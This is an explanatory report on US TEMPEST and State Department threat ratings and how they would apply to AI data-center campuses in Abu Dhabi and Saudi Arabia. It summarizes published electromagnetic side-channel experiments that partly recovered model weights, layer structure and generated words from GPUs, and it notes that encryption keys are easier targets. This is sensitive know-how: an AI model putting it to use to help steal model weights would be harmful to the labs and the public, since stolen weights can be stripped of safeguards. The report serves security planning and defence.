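# Emanation threat ratings for AI data centers in the Gulf and other host countries

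## Leaking signals, model weights and the campuses being built abroad

Emanation threat ratings are the US government's estimates of how likely it is that someone in a given place will collect the signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident. All computers give off such signals, in the form of radio waves, fluctuations in the current they draw, and sound. Engineers call the signals compromising emanations if an eavesdropper could use them to recover the information inside the machine. TEMPEST is the government's name for these emanations and for the measures against them. Under US rules, a location is rated as a high, medium or low threat environment, and the rating helps determine how much protection an American facility there needs.

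For most of their history the ratings mattered to embassies, military bases and the contractors who build secure rooms. They may now have a new use, because American companies and their partners are building very large AI data centers abroad, above all in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and some of the models that may run there would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The US government keeps the ratings of individual countries secret, so outsiders have to infer how a Gulf campus would fare, using the published rules and public facts about the sites.

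### How information leaks

*Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, traces the accidental discovery of leaking signals to the Second World War, when Bell Labs was making encryption equipment for the US Army and Navy. During a test of a teletypewriter, engineers noticed that a distant oscilloscope reacted to it. One of them studied the trace and found that he could read the message without breaking the cipher, because the machine gave off the plaintext while encrypting it.

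Signals like this leave a building by three routes. Radiated emanations travel through the air as electromagnetic waves, which circuits emit when they switch and their currents change. Jaikaran and Benson estimate that a well-placed antenna can pick them up as far as a mile away if there is little interference.

Conducted emanations leave along metal, such as power lines, signal cables and pipes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) gives an example of the information a power line can carry. The current drawn by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, shows whether the chip is training a model or running one. The method is meant to check whether operators use their chips as declared, and it recovers no part of the model, but a log of when a leading lab trains would interest an intelligence service.

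Acoustic emanations are sounds that can reveal information. In the memo's example, a recording of someone typing is enough to reconstruct a password. This method seems poorly suited to a data hall, because of the noise from the cooling fans, but much better suited to the control room next door, where people type and talk.

The US government has relied on distance, shielding, filtering (altering what escapes before it can travel) and masking (running many devices at once so that no single stream of data stands out) against all three. Jaikaran and Benson point out that large data centers already have some of this protection, since thousands of machines run side by side and the buildings stand at a distance from the public. They also doubt that many spies would try to reconstruct data from radio noise, because ordinary hacking gets them the data itself. Their exception is a foreign intelligence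 service that wants to collect passively and leave no trace. By extension, reconstruction makes more sense against a site with strong network defenses, because ordinary hacking yields less there.

In the US system, a government specialist called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) decides how much protection a building needs. The CTTA conducts an emanation review of the facility, or validates someone else's, and then recommends countermeasures. Much of the review depends on what surrounds the equipment, for which the rules use the term "inspectable space".

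The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *inspectable space* as the three-dimensional space around equipment handling classified or sensitive information where either interception is not considered practical or there is legal authority to find and remove an interceptor. A vault deep inside a mountain qualifies because nobody can pick up signals there, regardless of who owns the mountain. A parking lot across the road from a federal building can qualify because guards have the right to search the vans in it. The US government can often arrange both conditions at home, but abroad the right to search usually belongs to the host state, so a foreign tenant may have to rely solely on interception being impractical.

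### Why anyone would want the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Training them is very expensive, but anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards without paying for the training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the theft of model weights from a lab that is close to automating AI research, though commercial theft alone would justify guarding them. Such a lab gains more from using its best model to build the next one than from selling access to it, and a rival state that stole the weights would acquire the same capacity for research. The standard is therefore designed for an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time, up to $1 billion and a state's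 infrastructure. Besides the weights, it covers research software, the data that goes into a model and the text that comes out.

Weights don't change while the model runs, which helps an eavesdropper. A user may type a password only once in a morning, but the model uses the same weight in calculation after calculation. An eavesdropper can average many measurements of that weight to separate a faint signal from noise.

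### What experimenters have recovered so far

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this repetition to attack a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. With a probe held at the chip while it ran a toy two-layer image-recognition network, the attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, though a refinement recovered one weight after about 10,000. BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on an older chip in the same family, used around 15 million recordings over ten days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Both attacks depended on feeding the network inputs of the attacker's choosing, which a person outside a data center's fence can't easily do.

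Horvath and colleagues then tested an RTX 4090, a gaming card, from a meter away and through glass while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They tried to recover only one weight in each of three places, not the whole model, and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighboring weights. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates in one place, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They call this a proof of concept that nobody can yet exploit in practice, and say metal shielding would solve the problem at such distances.

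The design of a model is easier to get than its weights. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues worked out the number, type and dimensions of a network's layers from the radio emissions of five consumer GPUs. They got 97.6% of the layer structure and 94.0% of the settings right. Their equipment fitted in a backpack, and a concrete wall reduced accuracy by only a few points. Accuracy on the layers fell to 42.3% at seven meters, so an attacker would need to be within about six meters, such as in the corridor outside.

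*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent experiment, which tried to recover the words a model produces. The researchers placed a probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, as it ran a small language model. They identified which of 50 medical and other private words the model was producing 97.2% of the time. For words outside their training recordings, the correct word was among the top 100 of some 128,000 possibilities in 67% of cases. They also reconstructed the rough meaning of what the user had asked.

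These attacks are far from practical against a hall of data-center GPUs. The first obstacle is the amount of computation. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding a single weight of the language model takes up to 2^44 guesses (about 18 trillion), and the attacker has to check each guess against thousands of recordings. Repeating the search for every weight in a billion-weight model would take up to about 2 × 10^22 guesses, and the leading models are hundreds or thousands of times bigger.

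The surroundings in a data center also make an attack harder. At around two kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, a 200-megawatt site holds about 100,000 GPUs, all radiating at once. Operators split a large model across many chips, a case that Xiao and colleagues left for future work. In their tests, one Wi-Fi router a meter from the target reduced their accuracy on the layers by almost nine points. Racks of identical GPUs on every side would probably interfere at least as much.

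This is somewhat reassuring, but the published record comes from university groups with modest equipment, and much about TEMPEST remains classified, as Jaikaran and Benson note. An eavesdropper could also target the key that protects an encrypted copy of the weights. The key may be only 256 bits long, while the weights run to trillions of bits. Researchers have been extracting keys from electromagnetic leakage for decades, and Alhalawani and colleagues cite several such results. Someone who has copied the encrypted file from a cable elsewhere needs only the key to recover the model. If a data hall abroad ever leaks something important, the first loss seems more likely to be a key, an administrator's password or a customer's prompt than the weights themselves.

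### What Security Level 5 asks of a building

Security Level 5, or SL5, is a proposed standard of protection meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The term comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI labs to have the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft is version 0.1 and covers only what a lab has to plan years ahead, such as construction, which no one can retrofit quickly.

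Thiergart and colleagues model their draft on the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), an accredited room or building in which the US government handles highly classified intelligence. The draft adopts "an applicable subset" of the SCIF construction rules, known as ICD 705. Any system with a network path to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone," where walls, floor and ceiling form one enclosure without gaps. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must be shielded and unable to open. Power, ventilation and fire-suppression lines may pass through the enclosure only if it stays intact around them.

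Each route by which signals could leave the building has its own countermeasure. Radio-frequency shielding contains what the equipment radiates. Dedicated power conditioning, which smooths the supply, keeps anyone from inferring the equipment's activity from the power line. The walls must meet one of the two sound ratings the draft allows, so that nobody can listen through them. Wireless devices are banned, and the racks that process the most sensitive models have their own shielded cabinets inside the shielded room.

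How well this scales is uncertain. Most classified work happens in offices that draw kilowatts, while an AI hall draws tens or hundreds of megawatts, and all that power and the coolant it requires have to cross the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers.

They also leave open the TEMPEST zone classification. The same NIST glossary defines a *TEMPEST zone* as a designated area within a facility where equipment with suitable emanation characteristics may operate. Zones match equipment to its surroundings, since a machine that leaks signals can be acceptable deep inside a large controlled site but not next to a public street. Without a zone, builders in Texas and Abu Dhabi start from the same sentence about shielding despite their very different surroundings.

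Accreditation is another weakness. A government official must approve a SCIF, but the draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. A lab that adopted SL5 voluntarily would therefore accredit its own building, presumably without access to the secret location ratings that a CTTA can consult.

### The two campuses

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus is the largest such deployment outside the United States, and G42, the Emirati AI company, leads a consortium that includes American partners. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. At full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter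 of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due in 2026, and the timing will be close. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) said the first phase would start up before the end of the year. On November 17, with a little over six weeks left, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year," which is an expectation rather than a report that they had opened. That article is a press-release item, so it is not the best source.

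The same item gives the area of the campus as 26 square kilometers. If the site were square, a hall in the middle would be about 2.5 kilometers from the nearest fence. That is more than the one-mile antenna range that Jaikaran and Benson give, and about 400 times the working range of Xiao and colleagues. A site this large would do much to make intercepting radiated signals impractical. The layout may change, though, because the UAE is revising the plan after the Iran war, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

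Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain's largest planned campus is 6 gigawatts. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that a builder won the infrastructure contract in September 2026. Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have also started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts at Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Humain invited bids for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

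How much of this Humain will finish depends on money and tenants. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that the company plans a stock-market listing and is seeking billions in outside capital, and warns that finding customers could be difficult. Humain has since found some, and *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius signed on in October. *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) reported new financing on November 9. Humain has also agreed with Nvidia on another 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 for an American customer. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) does not identify that customer, so outsiders can't tell whose models, if any, will run there.

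## What high, medium and low threat mean in the US TEMPEST rules

An official who had to rate the emanation threat around these campuses would work from rules that date to November 1993. That month the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NSTISSC) issued NSTISSI 7000, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities*. NSTISSC was an interagency committee with its secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), and it later became the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). The instruction sorts places outside the United States into high, medium and low threat environments and sets out which facilities in each need a TEMPEST review.

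The government classified the instruction, NSTISSI 7000, as Confidential, the lowest of its three classification levels. Part of it became public because John Young, of the online archive Cryptome, requested TEMPEST documents under the Freedom of Information Act and appealed when the NSA refused. Black (2000), the NSA official who decided the appeal, released three documents in full and five in part, including NSTISSI 7000, and withheld two.

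The text in circulation is Cryptome's transcription of that paper copy, with rows of x's where the NSA blacked out words. It contains typing errors ("TE14PEST" appears once), so no conclusion should depend on a single letter. Official documents support its outline. The Federal Aviation Administration's order *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities*, which applied the instruction to the agency's own buildings, has the same definition of inspectable space and the same six factors for a review, but it omits the threat criteria because they are classified. A 2001 U.S. Air Force assessment form has boxes for low, medium and high threat outside the United States and its possessions. The blank form is public but becomes Confidential once filled in.

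### The legible words

The NSA blacked out nearly all the text of the three definitions. The definition of a high threat environment begins "one in which the," and little more is legible after that than "equipment and the" and "United States that would otherwise." In the medium definition, almost nothing is legible before the last words, "exploitation were discovered." The low definition begins "one in which a close" and ends with the same phrase about discovery. The noun after "close" is missing, and the rule would differ depending on which of several possible nouns belongs there.

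Two of the definitions mention the discovery of an exploitation, and the instruction's background section names "political risks" and "intelligence capabilities within the targeted country" as factors. The raters therefore seem to have considered both whether eavesdropping would work and what would happen if the eavesdropper were caught. The legible text doesn't show whose political risk this is, or whether it raises or lowers a rating.

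### What each rating triggers

More of the text of the rules on reviews is legible. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (2007) adds a desk assessment in which staff first work out whether the threat is serious enough to require a review by the CTTA.

| Threat environment | What the legible text requires | What the NSA blacked out | A facility with only unclassified information |
|---|---|---|---|
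| High | The highest levels of countermeasures, and a review of equipment handling anything from Unclassified to Top Secret | Most of the definition | Needs a review |
| Medium | No countermeasures for facilities that process only unclassified information | Which facilities need a review, including two numbered conditions | Gets no countermeasures |
| Low | A review for Top Secret, and for Secret under certain conditions | The type of foreign premises that counts, and most of the other condition | No legible requirement |

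In a low threat environment, a facility that processes Secret information needs a review if it lies within 200 meters of certain premises connected with a country on a threat list. The NSA blacked out the noun for the premises. A similar passage in Annex B, which explains how to conduct a review, uses the word "establishments," but more blacked-out words follow it. The premises may include embassies, company offices or both. Such a facility also needs a review if it meets a second condition, but the only clear part of that condition is a reference to an "entity other than a federal department/agency."

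The 200 meters is the distance to a neighbor, and it determines whether a Secret facility needs a review. It is separate from the distances in NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a companion document that the NSA released in full. Those distances refer to the inspectable space around a facility, in bands of under 20 meters, 20 to 100 meters and over 100 meters, and they affect how to install the equipment. For ordinary commercial machines, the guidance warns of possible TEMPEST hazards if the inspectable space is 100 meters or less, but has no such warning for larger spaces.

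NSTISSC stated explicitly that a review need not lead to any countermeasures. If the CTTA finds that they are needed, he or she recommends the most cost-effective measure that keeps the emanations within the inspectable space, and a department official makes the decision. The 1995 guidance advises builders not to commit money before the CTTA agrees, because they might buy expensive protection they don't need or omit protection that is required.

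This is hard to reconcile with the requirement for the highest levels of countermeasures in a high threat environment. Most likely, the review determines what "highest" means for a particular building. A vault with a kilometer of guarded ground around it might need very few countermeasures, even in a hostile capital.

### Unclassified weights under a rule written for secrets

Model weights are commercial property and ordinarily unclassified. Read literally, the instruction therefore applies to a hall that holds nothing but weights only if the host country is a high threat environment. In a medium threat environment, the text rules out countermeasures for such a hall, and in a low threat environment, the legible requirements start with information classified Secret.

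The same two-terabyte file could therefore get a review in one country and none across the border, although a thief would gain just as much in either. The rule's drafters presumably had paperwork in mind, such as an embassy's unclassified memos, which are worth shielding only where a hostile service collects everything it can. The rule makes much less sense for a file that a state might spend up to $1 billion to steal, the budget the SL5 draft assumes.

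Even a high threat rating might not make the instruction apply to an AI data center. The instruction covers national security systems and binds federal departments, agencies and their agents, including contractors, consultants and licensees. A lab that serves its model to banks from Abu Dhabi is not running a national security system. If the lab also runs the model for the Pentagon, it is a contractor, but the instruction covers only the system it runs for the Pentagon.

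The government may protect more unclassified information than the legible text shows. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) uses the term "classified information" to include some unclassified information, and leaves the details to a separate Secret volume. The extra protection would most likely apply to equipment in high threat environments, but it could also apply elsewhere, and a lab without access to that volume can't plan for its requirements.

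The government could bring weights under the rule by classifying them, but that would make them hard to keep on a foreign campus. eCFR's *Safeguarding*, the online text of the federal regulation on protecting classified information, allows overseas storage only at facilities controlled by the US government unless a treaty or international agreement provides otherwise. A campus built by a consortium under an Emirati company isn't such a facility, so the US and the UAE would need an agreement that covered it.

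A lab could also treat its weights as if they were Top Secret. The SL5 draft does roughly this by borrowing the construction rules for SCIFs. The lab would then want a review in every host country, and the rating would affect only how much protection to build. But a CTTA has to be a US government employee with at least three continuous years of TEMPEST experience, so a lab can't appoint its own. It could hire a former CTTA, who would no longer have the authority and might no longer see the current ratings.

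### Annex A rates places, and Annex C names attackers

NSTISSI 7000 has two secret annexes that list countries, and people often confuse them. Annex A rates the threat environment in host countries, so anyone planning an American facility abroad would consult it. Annex C names the governments capable of TEMPEST attacks, regardless of where they might carry them out.

The version of Annex A that the NSA partly released dates from March 1995. The government classified it as Secret, one level above the instruction itself, and the NSA withheld seven pages in full. No country names are legible. The paragraph on scope ends "the TEMPEST threat is low," but the NSA blacked out whatever places or conditions this refers to. Most of the text on the factors behind the ratings is also missing, except for fragments about "exploitation potential" and about intelligence services that target some kind of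 presence.

NSTISSC described the annex as an annual assessment, but in the covering memo it told agencies to destroy a previous version from June 1991, updated that September, and mentioned no version in between. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so agencies seem to have worked for more than three years with ratings that predated its collapse. If the current list is updated as slowly, a Gulf state's rating could easily be older than the data center campus built there.

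Annex C came six months later, in September 1995, to replace the FBI's National Security Threat List. The 1993 instruction had relied on that list, for example to decide which countries' premises counted for the 200-meter condition. It was the best source available in 1993, but according to a second memo, the FBI had compiled it without considering whether a country was capable of a TEMPEST attack. A government may run many spies in the United States and still be unable to reconstruct data from radio noise. The NSA's threat office therefore researched which governments had both the ability and the motive.

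Most of the correction sheet sent out with the memo is blacked out, but it shows where each change goes. Agencies had to amend the definition of a high threat environment, conditions in the rules for medium and low ones, and the location factor in Annex B. The changes were meant to remove the FBI's list, so each of those passages probably referred to it. If so, the presence of a capable attacker may be part of what makes a place high-threat, though the blacked-out words could add other requirements.

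Some of the names in Annex C are legible because the censor did a poor job. Whoever blacked out the page used something like a crayon, and the print showed faintly through it. Cryptome made photocopies that lightened the crayon until the darker type underneath stood out. It recovered 15 names this way:

- Nine without a question mark: China, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Taiwan.
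- Six with a question mark: Bulgaria, Cuba, the Czech Republic, Norway, Poland and Slovakia.

These readings are uncertain because they are Cryptome's interpretation of a smudged photocopy, and the archive asked its readers for corrections. Other names remain hidden, and the NSA withheld two more pages. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is among the recovered names, but that is very weak evidence that they were not on the list. One entry shows only an initial S, which could stand for Sweden, Switzerland, Syria, Saudi Arabia or another name. The x's after it are the transcriber's filler and don't indicate the word's length.

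It is also unclear what being on the list meant. According to the memo, the listed countries had "demonstrated hostile intentions toward U.S. interests" and were known to exploit emanations, a description that fits the Netherlands poorly. The annex itself refers to countries able to use TEMPEST against the US government. A footnote marks some of them as known to have done or possessed something further, but the key words are blacked out. The annex's wording fits the recovered names better, so they are best read as countries that could carry out an attack rather than countries that had done so.

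If most of the readings are right, the list included several American allies. France, Germany and the Netherlands were members of NATO in 1995, and Japan had a defense treaty with the United States. The FBI's list for 1999–2000, which Cryptome reproduced for comparison, had 13 entries and no NATO member. Only China, Taiwan and, less certainly, Cuba appear on both lists.

Suppose that France's intelligence service can collect emanations. It could target an American office in Paris, or one in a third country where a French agent can rent the apartment next door. Annex C would have a single entry for France in both cases, while Annex A would rate France and the third country separately. A host state with no TEMPEST capability of its own could also be a dangerous place to build if capable services operate there freely. A Gulf host's absence from a list of attackers would therefore be weak evidence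 of its threat rating as a location.

### Reviewing a hall that holds frontier weights

Annex B requires a CTTA to evaluate at least six factors: location, volume, sensitivity, perishability, physical control and the emanation profile of the equipment. A CTTA could, for example, apply them to a 200-megawatt data hall in Abu Dhabi that serves one of the leading AI models.

Location includes how close the hall is to establishments of the listed countries and of any other country that could pose a technical threat. The size of the campus helps by keeping outside establishments farther away, but the CTTA would still have to check who else is on the site, because other tenants, builders and equipment suppliers may have offices there.

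Volume means the number of pages, messages or screens the facility processes at each level of classification. The hall processes no classified material, so its volume by that measure is zero. Measured by bulk, two terabytes is equivalent to about a billion typed pages. Neither number reflects how often an eavesdropper could measure the same weight. A model that uses all its weights for every word, and produces 50 words a second, uses each weight 50 times a second. At that rate, it would take about 11 hours to repeat a calculation 2 million times, the number of recordings Horvath and colleagues used in their experiment on a gaming card. An eavesdropper outside a hall would probably need far more recordings, but the hall runs all year.

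The annex uses the sensitivity of a facility's information to judge how likely an adversary is to target it, and gives examples such as nuclear weapons data and the nuclear war plan. Model weights carry no such label, although a facility holding them would rank high as a likely target. The FAA's version of this factor also covers the sensitivity of unclassified information, so a CTTA following it could at least record how sensitive the weights are.

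Perishability is how quickly information loses its value. Weights look fairly perishable compared with a war plan, because a better model may replace them within a year. But a stolen copy keeps working, and even a lead of a few months may be worth stealing. An encryption key can stay valuable for as long as the weights it protects, because changing the key, even weekly, doesn't protect an encrypted file that someone has already copied.

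Physical control has the longest entry in the annex. The CTTA has to consider badges, alarms, parking, the number of guards and their hours, and procedures for people without clearances, such as cleaners, vending-machine staff, and telephone and power technicians. The CTTA also has to establish who has the authority to inspect or remove people who could exploit emanations. An AI hall regularly needs electricians, coolant engineers and hardware technicians on site. In Abu Dhabi, who may search them depends on Emirati law and whatever the tenant has negotiated.

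For the equipment profile, the CTTA would look for test results on the machines themselves, which the published experiments on smaller hardware don't supply. Without them, the 1995 guidance would put the GPUs in its category for untested equipment, the one that needs more than 100 meters of inspectable space to avoid a warning. The CTTA could order measurements on site, but the results would soon be out of date because operators often move and replace hardware. Under the Air Force's 2007 instruction, moving equipment cancels a waiver.

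A review like this would probably lead to few requirements for radio signals and more for the power and cooling lines, which cross the fence however far out it is. Physical control would be the hardest question, because the tenant can't resolve it by spending more on the building.

### CNSSI 7000 and current practice

In May 2004 the committee, by then renamed CNSS, issued a successor under the same title, numbered CNSSI 7000. Its text is not public. The U.S. Air Force lists it as a Confidential document with an unclassified title and says it contains a restricted definition of "special category" information. The NSA released a related document, CNSS's *NONSTOP Evaluation Standard* (2002), only in April 2014 and with deletions, so it may be a long time before CNSSI 7000 is released.

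Some evidence suggests that the 2004 instruction kept the three ratings. In 2007, the Air Force still told its staff to record assessments on the form that has boxes for low, medium and high threat. It also still covered unclassified information "in some instances." No public source shows whether the 2004 instruction kept the 200-meter condition or the sentence that exempts unclassified facilities in medium threat countries. The conclusion that weights are covered only in a high threat host therefore rests on the 1993 text and may not hold under the 2004 text.

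CNSSI 7000 remains in use. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an overview of Pentagon policy from November 2025, lists it, and a Defense Department checklist from June 2026 cites it as "May 2004, as amended." In August 2026, however, the federal regulation on classified information still referred to the 1993 instruction, and said only that agency heads "may apply" countermeasures in accordance with it. The FAA cancelled its own order, *Tempest Countermeasures for Facilities* (1995), in October 2015.

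The June 2026 checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), is the clearest guide to current practice. TEMPEST considerations apply to every location outside the continental United States, but only to selected locations within it. Whether a site needs countermeasures depends on its location and the classification level of the information it handles. Inspectors ask to see an assessment, check that a CTTA conducted it, and look for any countermeasures it required. A site can pass without filters or shielded walls if the risk was properly considered and documented.

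New Zealand, a US ally, also treats foreign sites as a special case. Its signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, applies its guidance on emanation threat assessments to all New Zealand agencies located abroad, and likewise keeps the assessment method confidential.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a separate form for SCIFs, the *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*. Applicants use it to report how many meters separate the building from the boundary of its compound in each direction. A company may give that figure if it alone controls the compound and guards it around the clock. Otherwise it has to give the distance from the SCIF to the nearest limit of its inspectable space. An American tenant that leases one hall on a campus run by G42 and its partners would not have sole control of the compound. It might therefore have to report the few meters between the hall and the service road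 outside instead of the 2.5 kilometers to the fence.

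## The State Department's technical threat list and what it demands of a building

The State Department's Security Environment Threat List (SETL) grades American diplomatic posts for several kinds of danger. These grades are separate from the TEMPEST ratings, and they help determine who may build a secure room abroad, what the builders may use and who must watch them. The technical threat rating, which covers spying with devices such as a microphone in a wall, matters most for construction. It has four levels (critical, high, medium and low), while the TEMPEST rules have three, so "high" may not mean the same thing on both lists.

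### Six grades for every post

The grades go back at least to the 1990s. A former head of diplomatic security recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that officials designed them mainly to decide where to send money and staff. There are now six categories, according to the department's inspector general (State Department OIG, 2024): political violence, human intelligence (spying through people, such as a recruited cleaner), technical, crime, indigenous terrorism and transnational terrorism.

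A post has a separate level in each category, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about a Gulf city's technical rating from its reputation for safe streets. A government that watches its streets closely may also be good at watching buildings, so a city with safe streets could easily have a high technical threat level.

According to *Diplomatic Security* (2014), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the process starts when officials at each post fill out a questionnaire. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security derives a threat level from the answers, and officials at the post and in Washington review it until they settle on a final one. A low threat would have a minor impact on American diplomats, a medium threat a moderate one, a high threat a serious one and a critical threat a grave one.

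These definitions fit an AI campus badly because they measure harm to diplomats. A spy service that ignored the embassy and targeted only a data center might barely affect the rating.

The directorate that assigns the levels also has little obvious expertise in bugs and antennas. Its stated mission is "to protect life safety," according to State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, Threat Investigations and Analysis Directorate* (2016), and the analysts who contribute to the list work mainly on terrorism. Much of the technical knowledge probably comes from outside the directorate. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Physical Security* page, the center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, passes on the intelligence agencies' information for the technical and human intelligence categories.

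Official accounts differ on how often the list changes. *Physical Security of Facilities Abroad* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual, and *Intelligence and Threat Analysis*, an old department web page, both say the department publishes it twice a year. By 2014 GAO was describing an annual list, and in 2024 the inspector general wrote that the department assesses threat levels at least once a year. The counterintelligence center still calls the list "biannual," which may be left over from the older schedule. Even annual revisions would be much more frequent than those of the TEMPEST list in the 1990s.

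The ratings can be inaccurate even though they are revised often. GAO found that the department didn't use all the information it had when it set threat levels. For example, it didn't consider that some posts had needed more protection than the standards required. GAO was studying defenses against physical attack, so its finding doesn't show that any technical rating was wrong, but the same bureau produces both kinds of rating.

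There is also some pressure to keep ratings down. The former security chief wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that ambassadors often complained when their threat levels rose even one notch, because they worried the extra precautions would stop their staff from doing their jobs. If American companies had billions of dollars invested in a nearby campus, more people would have a reason to object to a higher rating.

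### Why a country's rating is Secret

The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), its building criteria for secure rooms, classifies the SETL, including each country's threat category, as Secret. A vulnerability or recommended countermeasure from a TEMPEST review is at least Confidential, the level below Secret, if it appears with the building's location, but unclassified if it appears only with an identification number that nobody can trace to the location.

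The intelligence community's construction rules contain a similar warning. These rules, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), put the SCIF standards known as ICD 705 into practice. Under them, anyone who writes a threat level next to the name of a city or country normally has to protect the page as carefully as the list itself. The center added the warning in 2012, perhaps because people had been putting ratings into ordinary planning documents.

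None of these rules gives a reason for the secrecy, but several are easy to infer. A published "high" would amount to a public accusation against the host government or whoever operates there. A spy service could also learn from it how much of its work the Americans had noticed, and could learn from a published "low" where American buildings are likely to have the least protection.

The government has been less consistent about whether the category names are secret. In 2014, GAO named three of the categories (violence, terrorism and crime) but wrote that the other two were classified. By elimination, those were human intelligence and technical, which the State Department had already named in its public manual in 2006.

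Construction rules can also reveal a site's threat rating. An outsider who learned that the plasterers at an American site abroad needed Top Secret clearances could infer that the technical threat there was probably high or critical, because Secret clearances are enough elsewhere. Planning documents for these sites therefore need protection even if they don't include a threat level.

An AI company's cleared employees working on a government contract might learn the rating of a Gulf capital, but they couldn't share it with an Emirati partner or with uncleared engineers designing an adjacent data hall.

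### How the list enters a TEMPEST review

A CTTA reviewing a site abroad takes the general level of technical threat from the SETL. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also requires the CTTA to use a list kept by the NSA for specific technical information. Both lists are classified. The NSA's list may derive from Annex A or Annex C of the 1990s TEMPEST rules, but no public document confirms this.

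Neighbors matter as well as the host country. The center calls it critical to identify the other occupants of the same building and of those next to it. It also warns that a site may need extra countermeasures in areas where countries with a high or critical technical threat have a diplomatic presence. A building in a low-rated country could therefore need extra protection because of a nearby embassy. If China or Russia is rated high or critical, which seems likely but isn't public, this warning applies to most of the world's capitals.

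### Three categories, with low and medium together

For construction, the four technical threat levels become three categories. Category I covers highly vulnerable buildings where the threat is critical or high. Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the threat is high. Category III covers buildings wherever the threat is medium or low.

The difference between Categories I and II depends on what makes a building vulnerable, for which the center refers to the standards of the Overseas Security Policy Board, a group of about 20 agencies chaired by the State Department. A sturdy building in a critical-threat location doesn't clearly fit any category, but it most likely counts as Category I, since the places under the greatest threat would otherwise have no rule for such buildings.

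Medium and low ratings share a category, so an agency faces the same requirements for walls, clearances and materials under either. A low rating's one advantage is for projects in other countries. Some materials are hard to inspect for hidden devices, so builders must ship them securely from the United States, a secure logistics facility or a "low threat third party country." A host with a low rating could therefore be a useful depot for an American site in a more dangerous country nearby.

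Every SCIF abroad also needs what the center calls security in depth, meaning layers of protection that make it more likely that someone will detect an intruder before he reaches the room. At home this is optional. The requirement sounds demanding, but one layer from a short list is enough:

- a military base, embassy compound or similar site (a contractor's compound needs its own response force of US persons);
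- a building with its own access controls and alarms;
- controlled offices around the room, with alarms;
- a fenced compound with controlled gates.

The accrediting official, who approves the SCIF, may also devise other measures. A Gulf campus with a fence and guarded gates would probably meet this requirement when it opened. In Categories II and III, the official may depart from other parts of the guidance if the security layers are good.

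Many building sites are far from any American post, so the center lets a site without its own rating take that of the closest rated city in the same country, or that of the capital if no other place is listed. Stargate UAE would presumably take the rating of the embassy in Abu Dhabi.

The rule works less well for Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The United States has an embassy in Riyadh and consulates in Jeddah and Dhahran. If all three have ratings, Oxagon would take Jeddah's, although Jeddah is about 800 kilometers away. Amman and Cairo are much closer but don't count because they are in other countries. Jeddah is a large port city, and an inspector would learn very little from its rating about who could put an antenna or a bug near an industrial site in the desert.

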